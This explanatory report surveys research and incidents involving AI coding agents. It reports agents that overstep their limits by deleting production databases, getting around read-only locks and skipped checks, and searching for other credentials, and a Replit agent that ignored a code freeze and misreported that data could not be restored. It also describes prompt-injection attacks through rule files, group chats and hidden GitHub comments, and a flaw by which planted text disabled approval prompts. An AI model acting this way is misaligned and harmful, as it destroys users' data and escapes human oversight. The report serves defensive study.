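*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 test of this risk called AIShellJack. The researchers put 314 attack texts into rule files for two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They then gave the agent an ordinary programming task in one of five real projects and recorded which commands it ran. The attacks' success rates ranged from 41 to 84 percent. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so these figures describe the agents of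 mid-2025.

AIShellJack recorded commands that the agents executed, whereas the AIOps study counted proposed repairs. The commands included searches for passwords and keys, new user accounts and changes to login settings. The agents also adapted to their surroundings. One agent looking for cloud credentials started by searching the whole disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the user's home folder. An attacker using an agent can therefore state a goal and let the model work out the steps, whereas ordinary malware may fail on a computer its author didn't anticipate.

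Removing the agent's terminal access did not fully prevent the attacks, because the agent could write harmful code into the project for the developer to run later. Liu and colleagues also describe a flaw in Copilot that let attackers use planted text to change the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. A company that relies on permission prompts therefore has to stop the agent from editing the files that control those prompts.

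### Differences between sources

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the agent OpenClaw on a real server with working test accounts for email and chat. The 169 attacks arrived through seven sources: three group-chat services, email, local documents, public code repositories and pages on a text-sharing site. Across five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, overall success rates ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 percent, but an average over many sources can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

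All 15 group-chat attacks worked against every model. The most resistant model's overall rate of 10.7 percent over 169 attacks is about 18 successes, so group chat must have accounted for 15 of them. In these attacks, an unverified member of the group asked the agent for something harmful. Zhao and colleagues note that software can pass a chat message to the model in a role meant for instructions, even though an outsider wrote it. Many companies handle outages in a shared chat channel, so an operations agent that takes requests there needs some way to check who is asking.

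Attacks through code repositories also worked often, but there were only four. The researchers then added a filter for incoming text and a check on each action before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, these defences stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted 1 percent of 899 harmless actions. The researchers had tailored the defences to their own test and caution against treating them as general protection.

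### How common hidden instructions are

Laboratory tests show what an attack can do, but not how many people try it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for real attempts by searching 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that a person can't see on the page but an agent receives. About 4.9 million items contained such text, most of it harmless, such as notes to human editors. After filtering with two language models and reviewing the remaining 5,251 items by hand, they found 2,281 with hidden text addressed to AI agents, or about 16 per million items searched.

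| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Someone steers what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | 16% |
| A project restricts, identifies or traps contributors' agents | 345 | 15% |
| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 | 2% |

Attacks made up about one in 3.3 million items. Another search, of the introductory files in two million popular projects, found four attacks. Even a strong model had difficulty telling attacks from legitimate instructions. Of the 1,019 items that the second model had labelled as attacks and that reached the reviewers, only 32 were real. The reviewers found the other 11 among items that the model had put in a milder category. A count without human review would have overstated the number of attacks many times over.

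The attackers seem to have chosen their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues, and 19 were in projects owned by six large technology companies. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the project's configuration first. The most common aim was stealing secrets, which 19 attacks attempted. Another 16 tried to make the agent do work for the attacker, though a single account made 11 of those attempts. The remaining eight tried to forge the agent's decision, for example by telling it that an issue had already passed review.

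Hidden text addressed to agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. Nearly all of this growth came from legitimate uses, especially from projects coordinating their own agents. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June and 4 in September. The growth in legitimate use still creates a risk, because anyone who can comment can copy the hidden markers a project leaves for its agents. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found markers that record an approval or a skipped check. They did not see an attacker forge one, and did not test whether the agents check who wrote a marker.

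The researchers also replayed the 43 attacks on five recent models with imitation tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in eight cases, or 19 percent. A company might well choose a model like this to read every new issue because it is cheap. Removing the HTML comments stopped every attack, but it also removes the instructions that projects write for their own agents. The researchers recommend filtering by author, so that the agent sees hidden text only from the project's own members and bots.

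These results give little reassurance about false evidence, because the search covered only hidden text. A misleading diagnosis can appear openly in a bug report and look like an ordinary user's guess. GitHub also does not hold the production logs that the AIOps attack used. The GitHub figures are therefore a lower limit for one kind of attack on one site. The problem may be much worse in imported instruction files. A scan by the security company Snyk, cited by Liu and colleagues, found critical security problems in 13.4 percent of 3,984 agent skills, which are instruction files that people share for particular tasks.

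### From attempts to confirmed harm

A planted instruction does damage only if an agent reads it, acts on it and has the necessary access. Nakibly and Babo recorded attempts but did not investigate what the targeted agents did. Some of the attempts may have come from security researchers, since six of the 43 were meant to send data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, the text of 34 attacks was still in place, some of it in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent looking for earlier cases could still find it.

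Tenet's test came closer to real harm than the AIOps, AIShellJack and LivePI attacks, which all took place in systems that the researchers controlled. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that agents at more than 100 companies, including one of the largest American technology firms, ran Tenet's test code. This shows that the attack works outside a laboratory, but none of these studies documents a theft or an outage that a hostile attacker caused.

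That is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a victim might not recognise the attack. SC Media points out that the Sentry attack looks like authorised activity to conventional security tools, because the developer's own agent runs the code from the developer's account. After a harmful database downgrade at the booking company, the logs would show a routine repair by an authorised agent.

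## How agents misread context and act on the wrong target

An agent can also damage a production system even when nobody has planted anything in its context. The context often lacks a fact that the next command depends on, such as which database a settings file points to or which of three old branches the engineer means. The agent often picks the most likely answer and runs the command, where a careful colleague would ask first.

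Everyday work pressures can lead agents to take unauthorised actions more often than attacks do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 87 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair contained a malicious instruction, and the other contained an ordinary work pressure. The agents did something their user had not authorised in 23.5 percent of runs with an ordinary pressure and 17.6 percent of runs with an attack. The attacks resembled familiar forms of prompt injection, so new kinds of attack might reverse the result.

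### Four errors about a request

An agent can be wrong about which environment it is working in, which object to change, how much to change, or whether the user has agreed to the change. Anthropic's incident log has examples of each.

In one case, an agent attempted migrations, which change the structure of a database, on a production database. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, but an agent that believed it was working on a test copy could have run the same commands. Production is easy to mistake for a test copy because the command is often identical for both, and only a setting determines where it runs. At the booking company, an engineer who looked into a customer's complaint in the morning might leave the shell connected to production. An agent that used that shell for a load test in the afternoon would run the test against production. The loss of PocketOS's production database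 also reportedly began with a staging task.

The agent asked to "cancel my job" had the right cluster but no job name. It searched for the most similar name, which would have returned a match even if none of the jobs belonged to the user.

Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and an engineer usually has some on a personal computer and others on the team's server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the names of old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Deleting by pattern can also remove branches that the agent has never examined.

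Repairs can go too far in the same way. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents on infrastructure tasks, reports a repair in which an agent deleted live data from a copy of a Cassandra database. In another case, an agent wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group after a network fault. A screened review of the logs from 515 trials found these two destructive file operations and one other. The review may have missed some, so the count is not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

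An agent can also know exactly what a command will do but be wrong about whether the user agreed to it. In Anthropic's log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips it. Another agent hit a login error and searched settings files for other keys. In both cases, the user had asked for the result but had not agreed to the method. In a similar task from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account.

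### Questions and locked files

Users often ask about a change before deciding whether to make it. A user who asks "Why is this slow?" wants an explanation, but an agent may respond by rewriting the code. Lim and Neo (2026) tested this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue each one as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

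These figures include harmless edits. A person checked ten of the verdicts and disagreed with three, all of which involved changes to comments or documents that did not affect how the program ran. Lim and Neo kept the strict count because the user hadn't asked for those edits either. The number of sessions with a change to working code would matter more to a production team, and it is probably much lower.

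In another of their scenarios, the user asked for a feature that required editing a read-only file. The agents got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. A lock may be a deliberate protection or just a wrong setting, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against changing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the lock in any session, which suggests that they had misread it. Kimi K3 still got around it in 13 sessions. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a workaround, so clearer context would not have been enough.

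### How UnderSpecBench makes a request vaguer

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures what agents do when a harmless request leaves out important facts. Its 69 task families come from DevOps, the work of developing and running software, and include deleting stale branches, restarting a deployment, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. One source is GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

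Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. It varies along three axes:

- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a request that leaves the agent to work out whether the user wants anything done now. The vaguer levels also add hints of a production setting.
- Target has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
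- Blast radius has two levels, a contained system and a shared or production system.

Combining the levels gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings for each family, or 2,208 prompts in all. The researchers wrote the clearest version of each request by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases. The axes correspond to the action, the object and the environment, which are three of the four attributes used to decide whether to allow a request in a standard access control model from NIST, the US standards institute. The fourth, who is asking, doesn't vary in the test.

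The family about stale branches shows how this works. The wordings below illustrate the axes and are not the benchmark's own prompts.

| What changes | Example of a request |
|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | "Delete the branch old-search from my practice repository. I no longer need it." |
| The target is less clear | "Delete the old search branch from my practice repository." |
| The target is unclear | "Delete the old one from my practice repository." |
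| The intent is unclear | "The branch old-search is still in my practice repository." |
| The blast radius is larger | "Delete the branch old-search from the repository the whole team releases from." |

The agent needs only one command for the first request. If the repository contains old-search, search-v1 and search-backup, the second request could mean any of them. The agent can look up their dates and pick the oldest, but the dates don't show which one the user had in mind. The third request could mean any unused branch. The fourth is less dangerously vague, because the agent knows which branch the user means and only has to decide whether to act. The last request is as clear as the first, but a mistake would affect everyone on the team.

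After each run, a program compares the system's state with its state before the run. It records a wrong target if the agent changed anything other than the intended object. It records excess scope if the agent did more than the task required, which includes using a needlessly broad command on the right object. One run can have both faults. If the agent only asks a question, the run counts as neither a success nor a violation.

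### What the agents did

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model: Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, and both of these models and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode. Depending on the combination, the agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs, including those in which they stopped or asked.

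The next table shows how each axis affected the runs in which an agent acted. Each axis goes from the clearest wording to the vaguest, or from a contained system to a shared one.

| Axis | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

Unclear targets did by far the most harm. The agents' actions were fully correct 67.9 percent of the time when the request named the target exactly, but only 8.6 percent of the time when it could refer to several targets. In the logs, the agents could use the tools well, but they inferred a plausible target from the surrounding files and changed it without checking. Vague intent did less harm because an agent that knows the target can often infer what the user wants done with it.

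Signs of high stakes hardly changed how often the agents acted, from 65.5 percent of runs on a contained system to 64.0 percent on a shared one. The test compared only two levels of stakes, so it might miss a reaction to a stronger warning. But Zhang and colleagues found something similar with newer models and a different method. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 17.9 percent of the time when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm and 20.8 percent when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing "careful, this is production" may therefore not make an agent much more cautious.

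How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the kind of system. On most types of task, such as sorting tickets or deleting build files, they did so in 14.4 to 37.6 percent of runs. The rate was 59.8 percent for deployments and web traffic, and 77.2 percent for infrastructure and monitoring, although the last figure comes from only a few task families. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the shared controls that these tasks go through. At the booking company, an agent told to stop sending visitors to one faulty server may have to edit a routing rule that covers all the servers.

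These figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. The researchers made the requests vague on purpose and switched off confirmations, so no one could stop a bad command. The agents worked in simulated systems without the tickets, team habits and earlier conversations that might have shown what the user meant. Two of the three models were small, and newer models may do better. However, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, newer models still exceeded their authority 19.2 percent of the time across 6,864 runs on 286 tasks, most of them outside software. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

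### Overeager actions on clear tasks

UnderSpecBench uses requests that a person might also misunderstand. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents go too far when a safe way to finish the task exists. Its benchmark, Overeager-Gen, has 500 scenarios, and the researchers ran about 7,500 tests on four coding agents.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the production passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files. It would still have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

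The study also found that a benchmark can hide this behaviour by accident if its prompts spell out what the user has agreed to. It compared requests with and without such a statement in 76 otherwise identical scenarios. With the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate of overeager actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. Two other models showed similar increases. This suggests that a line about what is off limits can help a lot, but the effect depends on the task. In the full benchmark, which also varied the files and the style of the requests, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

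How often an agent overstepped depended more on the harness than on the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of scenarios in Claude Code and 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Rates for the other harnesses and models mostly fell between these two.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports overeager actions in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs. This time OpenHands had the highest average of the four harnesses, at 36.16 percent, and Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands overstepped in 42.8 percent of runs. *SNARE* also counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves behind or removes any file that the task did not call for, even if the user would have accepted it. An agent that writes itself a notes file could therefore be counted as overeager in *SNARE* but not in the first study. The choice of harness made a large difference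 in both studies, but their results don't establish which harness is safest.

### Why real sessions look safer

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public. They used a language model to find every point where a developer objected to the agent's actions, and kept 16,118 cases with good evidence. In 90.50 percent of these cases, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. The damage was easy to reverse in another 8.44 percent and hard to reverse in eleven cases (0.07 percent), which included rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

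The 0.07 percent figure is far lower than the benchmark results, but the percentages measure different things. Overeager-Gen and SNARE report the share of test runs in which an agent overstepped, whether or not it did lasting harm. The 0.07 percent is the share of developers' complaints that involved lasting damage. Many of the other complaints were about faulty code or false reports of success. Only 10.20 percent were about an agent that went beyond the request on its own initiative, sometimes because it took a question as permission to edit. Another 26.95 percent were about an agent that misread the developer's intention, and in 44 percent of those the instruction had left out something important.

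The benchmarks are also designed to provoke unwanted behaviour. Every Overeager-Gen scenario contains something the agent should leave alone, while many real sessions do not. SNARE goes further by spending part of its budget on the kinds of scenario in which an agent has already misbehaved, and by adding small pressures to the requests. Qu and colleagues call their result an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method brings out the behaviour, and warn against reading it as a rate for normal work.

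Data from real sessions have a different bias, because Tang and colleagues could count only what a developer noticed and mentioned. If an agent deleted a file that nobody missed, or the developer restored it without mentioning it, the case is not in their data. The severity ratings are also rough. The language model that assigned them matched the experts' judgement 64 percent of the time, and with only eleven severe cases, a few errors would change the total considerably.

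Developers were also there to intervene. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied more than a quarter of the sessions, a user asked for an edit to an introductory file and the agent started installing software. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. In Tang and colleagues' data, 91.49 percent of visibly resolved problems needed a correction from the developer, and agents fixed only 2.99 percent by themselves. An agent that works overnight on a production system has no developer there to correct it.

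Production work probably also carries more risk than the average session in the study. When command-line agents damaged something, 7.82 percent of cases affected systems outside the project, compared with 1.60 percent for agents in a code editor. The study found eleven severe cases in 20,574 sessions, or at most one in about 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a company running a hundred sessions a day could expect a serious loss roughly every three weeks. Nobody has measured the rate for agents on production systems, but even this low rate gives a busy team reason to take precautions.

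### Asking before acting

An agent that is missing a fact can ask the user for it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness and type of task. This does not prove that asking prevented the errors, because an agent may ask more often when it is already being careful. The tests also used a simulated user who always answered, and a busy engineer may not always do so.

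In UnderSpecBench, DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in only 1.7 percent of runs, while Haiku 4.5 did so in about 40 percent. The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex harness and 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex encourages questions by giving the model a dedicated tool for asking them. If so, a company could get the same model to ask more often by changing the harness.

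But questions take time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during design or security work. An engineer who is already waiting for the agent would lose much less time. Too many questions also annoy people. Some complaints in Tang and colleagues' study came from developers who had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, but it kept asking.

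*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) defines the value of a clarification as the expected loss without it minus the loss from asking. If there is a one in ten chance that the agent has picked the wrong database table, and restoring the table would take eight hours, the expected loss is 48 minutes, so a question that takes the engineer 15 minutes is worth asking. If the target is a temporary store that rebuilds itself in five minutes, the same chance of error gives an expected loss of 30 seconds, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

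To apply this rule, an agent has to judge both how likely it is to be wrong and how bad the result would be. In UnderSpecBench, the agents asked more often as the target became less clear, so they had some sense of the likelihood, but they paid little attention to the potential damage. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, which asked more than any other combination, asked in 42.0 percent of runs on contained systems and 47.1 percent of runs on shared ones. A harness could make up for this by requiring a question before any change that is hard to undo, however confident the model is.

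Agents could interrupt users less by choosing their questions better. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that writes programs based on different possible answers and asks only if the programs would behave differently. An operations agent could use a similar test. If "the old one" might mean either of two branches, the agent should ask which one, unless both are already due for deletion. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) found that a multi-agent system could ask few questions on simple tasks and save them for harder ones.

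The timing of questions also matters. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before writing a new program with agents that could also ask along the way. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when all the questions came first, and 7 only when the agent could also ask later. With the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. This result doesn't fully apply to operations work. An agent at the booking company may not discover that there are three old branches until it has looked, so it makes more sense to let it read freely and settle its questions before the first command that changes anything.

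Asking the engineer for clarification helps least when the agent is wrong about the environment, because it won't ask about a fact it believes it already knows. An agent that finds three branches with similar names has an obvious reason to ask, but an agent connected to production may see no sign that a staging copy exists. The engineer can prevent some of these errors by naming the server and the database in the request. The harness could also add the name of the connected database to the context at the start of each session.

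## How credentials and backups set the size of the damage

When an agent confuses production with staging, the damage depends on what its account can change and how old the newest usable backup is. Suppose the booking company's agent tries to empty the table of hotel bookings in production instead of the staging copy. If its account can only read production data, the database refuses and the engineer just sees an error message. If the account can change the data and last night's backup works, the company loses the bookings made since then, and someone spends the evening restoring the rest. If the newest usable backup is three months old, guests will turn up at hotels that have no record of them.

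A credential is a password, key or token that identifies the account making a request to a system. Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its work requires. In four losses between July 2025 and July 2026, an agent had more access than its work required. All four began with ordinary work, and none of the reports on them mentions prompt injection.

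### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted about 30 hours after it happened.

On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task on the staging system when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at the hosting provider Railway. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose the command, but this one fits the events.

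The agent deleted the volume using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds. The backups were on the same volume, so the most recent copy Crane could recover was three months old. The agent had not asked him before acting, and Railway's API required no confirmation.

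On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing three months from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane wrote his account, nobody knew whether the rest of the data had survived. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway later reported that the company had recovered all of it. Railway keeps disaster copies at a separate site, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. News reports that repeat Crane's first account therefore overstate the permanent loss. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, correctly says that the data came back two days later but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product.

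Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make this option obvious. Most of the limits he describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. If Crane needed the token for the live site's domains, a narrower one might still have been able to delete the live database.

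Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had made the same mistake, deleting the volume with the production data while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer's account, mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and offered no way to recover the data. A company would therefore be unwise to count on its provider having a spare copy.

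### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he added the new site to the setup that already ran his course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate.

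He managed both with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without it, Terraform started to build everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. He later said in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had also told the agent not to touch production and to show him the list first.

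While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, and the production state file inside replaced the current one. The agent then suggested that deleting everything through Terraform would be simpler than removing items one at a time. Grigorev thought the state file was a list of duplicates, and the agent apparently did too, but the file now listed the live course platform.

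The agent's AWS access covered both sites, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' work. AWS deleted the automatic backups together with the database. Permission checks were switched off, but Grigorev saw the agent's suggestion, thought it made sense and let it go ahead.

AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick answer, he had to buy a better support plan, which added about 10 percent to his AWS bill.

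### A personal project, July 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the most recent of the four losses to 28 July 2026. One report collected there places it in early August, but Antipov (2026) had already described it on 30 July in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"), based on the developer's Reddit post.

While reworking some pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems with the data and its structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the structure. The comparison needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one in which Prisma replays earlier changes. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at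 the start of every run without asking. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped the live database.

Antipov says the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The agent may instead have known it was naming the live database but not that Prisma would wipe it. Either way, the agent had full access, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer had left the work to the agent and learned of the loss about ten minutes into the session, when the agent reported it. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the rest.

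This kind of loss also happens with models other than Claude. In the post *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes how an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

### Replit, July 2025

An earlier data loss at Replit, a service where people build apps by describing them to an agent, led the company to change how it sets up databases. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app there. He had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries then came back empty, the agent responded by running commands that deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies.

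The agent needed no special credential because the app used one database for both development and live data, though Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. Lemkin was working with the agent throughout, and after the loss it told him that nobody could restore the data. He later restored it himself and told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim. The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the loss "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

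### Exposure without loss

The same access can exist for months without causing damage. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers held credentials that could reach production databases. During debugging, two of the developers' agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and planned to rebuild, so the deletions were authorised and the company lost nothing.

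Salomon and colleagues argue that a security team should treat the combination of autonomy and production access as the fault, and keep the case open until someone changes it. A team that looked only at the outcome would close the case, and the setup would still have no control that could distinguish a scratch table from a customer table before a command ran. Salomon and colleagues base their argument on one anonymous case from their work at a security company, and they make no claim about how common such setups are. They recommend read-only access by default, extra access only when a task needs it, and a further authorisation step before any change to a production database's structure.

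### Which controls would have changed which loss

The table shows how the main controls might have changed the four losses. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, since nobody has rerun these incidents with different settings.

| Control | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Personal project | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate production credentials, out of the agent's reach | Prevents it | Prevents it if each site has its own cloud account | Prevents it if the agent works on a copy | Prevents it |
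| Read-only access to production | Prevents it | Prevents it, but also the clean-up | Prevents it, but also the repair | Prevents it |
| Short-lived credentials | Probably prevents it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Sandbox on the developer's computer | Helps if it hides the token | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Network limits | Help if they block Railway | No effect | No effect | No effect |
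| Delayed deletion | Quick recovery | Quick recovery | No effect | No effect |
| Backups the agent cannot delete | Faster recovery | Faster recovery | Fuller recovery | Little change, since a rollback worked |

Separation limits damage the most because it doesn't depend on the agent interpreting its context correctly. It would also limit what an attacker could do by controlling the agent through a log entry or a tool description.

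### Separate and narrower credentials

Separation takes money and effort, which is partly why small projects skip it. Grigorev told Rootly that if he had a team for each service, he would use separate AWS accounts for development and production. He works alone, so he kept the new site in the same AWS account, though he gave it its own Terraform project. He also decided against requiring formal approval for each production change, because he would be approving his own requests.

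A separate copy can also behave differently from the real system. Replit now runs development databases on its own infrastructure and production databases on another company's, and warns that the two differ in their settings, storage limits and connection behaviour, so a change that works in development may still fail in production. At the booking company, every search might run quickly on a small staging database, and the fault the agent is looking for would never appear.

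Read-only access suits that investigation because the agent can study the slow query on real data without being able to change the data. But it rules out repairs to live data, which is what the developer in the July 2026 case wanted. The agent could have written the fix and tested it on a copy, leaving the developer to apply it. That takes longer, and the developer may not have been able to judge the result, since the incident reports describe them as a "vibe coder", someone who builds software mainly by instructing an AI.

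For work that does need to change production, a company can issue a credential that expires after an hour or covers one task. The PocketOS token was long-lived and sat in a file until an agent found it. An expired token would have been useless. Expiry would not have helped Grigorev or the July developer, because both wanted their agent to have access at the time. Someone also has to grant temporary access, and that person may be unavailable during an overnight outage.

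### Sandboxes and network limits

Blocking dangerous commands may not stop an agent from doing the same damage another way. Grigorev recalls a post about an agent that could not run a deletion command, so it wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. A sandbox avoids this problem because the operating system, or the software that runs the agent, restricts what any of the agent's programs can do. According to Software Mansion's *Security*, a good sandbox usually lets the agent write only inside its working folder and protects sensitive folders elsewhere.

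Sandboxes are most useful against damage to the developer's own computer. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The agent had to rebuild a test environment while repairing some software. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the environment contained junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The only evidence is a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

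A sandbox would have stopped the deletion if the live files lay outside the agent's working folder and the sandbox checked where each link really led, but not if the developer had given the agent the whole project to work in. The project's version history was on the same computer, and the deletion damaged it beyond recovery. A copy on a remote server would have survived, but there wasn't one, which other developers criticised.

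The four database losses happened on a provider's computers, which a local sandbox does not control. A sandbox might have kept the PocketOS agent from reading the file with the token, but only if that file was outside the folders the agent could read.

The stricter the sandbox, the less the agent can do. Software Mansion gives the example of an agent that can't inspect a tab in the user's browser. In such a sandbox, the booking company's agent couldn't open the search page and watch which part loads slowly, so the engineer would have to describe it. If the sandbox also blocks production, the agent can't investigate a fault that appears only with real traffic.

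Network limits restrict which outside services the agent can contact. They work only with a sandbox, since an agent with an unrestricted shell can usually find another program that reaches the network. They would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the list of permitted services had excluded Railway. But the staging system was at Railway too, so a list that let the agent manage staging would probably have let it reach production. The other agents also had a legitimate reason to contact the systems they damaged.

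Network limits are more useful against theft, because an agent tricked by an attacker still needs somewhere to send the data. Software Mansion considers it impractical to prevent theft completely, because even an ordinary reply or a link can carry data out. Blocking the web also stops the agent from looking up release notes or downloading a missing package, so a company has to maintain a list of exceptions.

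### Tools that cannot empty a database

Madden, who works for Prisma, blames the database tools more than the agents. When some older tools block a command, their error message names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. In one case Madden cites, a request to add one field ended with 87 tables deleted, because a settings file pointed to production and the tool didn't check for this.

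Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database and no longer uses a shadow database, so the July 2026 command would have had nothing to wipe. Each planned change also records which version of the database it applies to and does not run on any other. This check would only catch a change meant for staging if the booking company's staging and production databases were at different versions.

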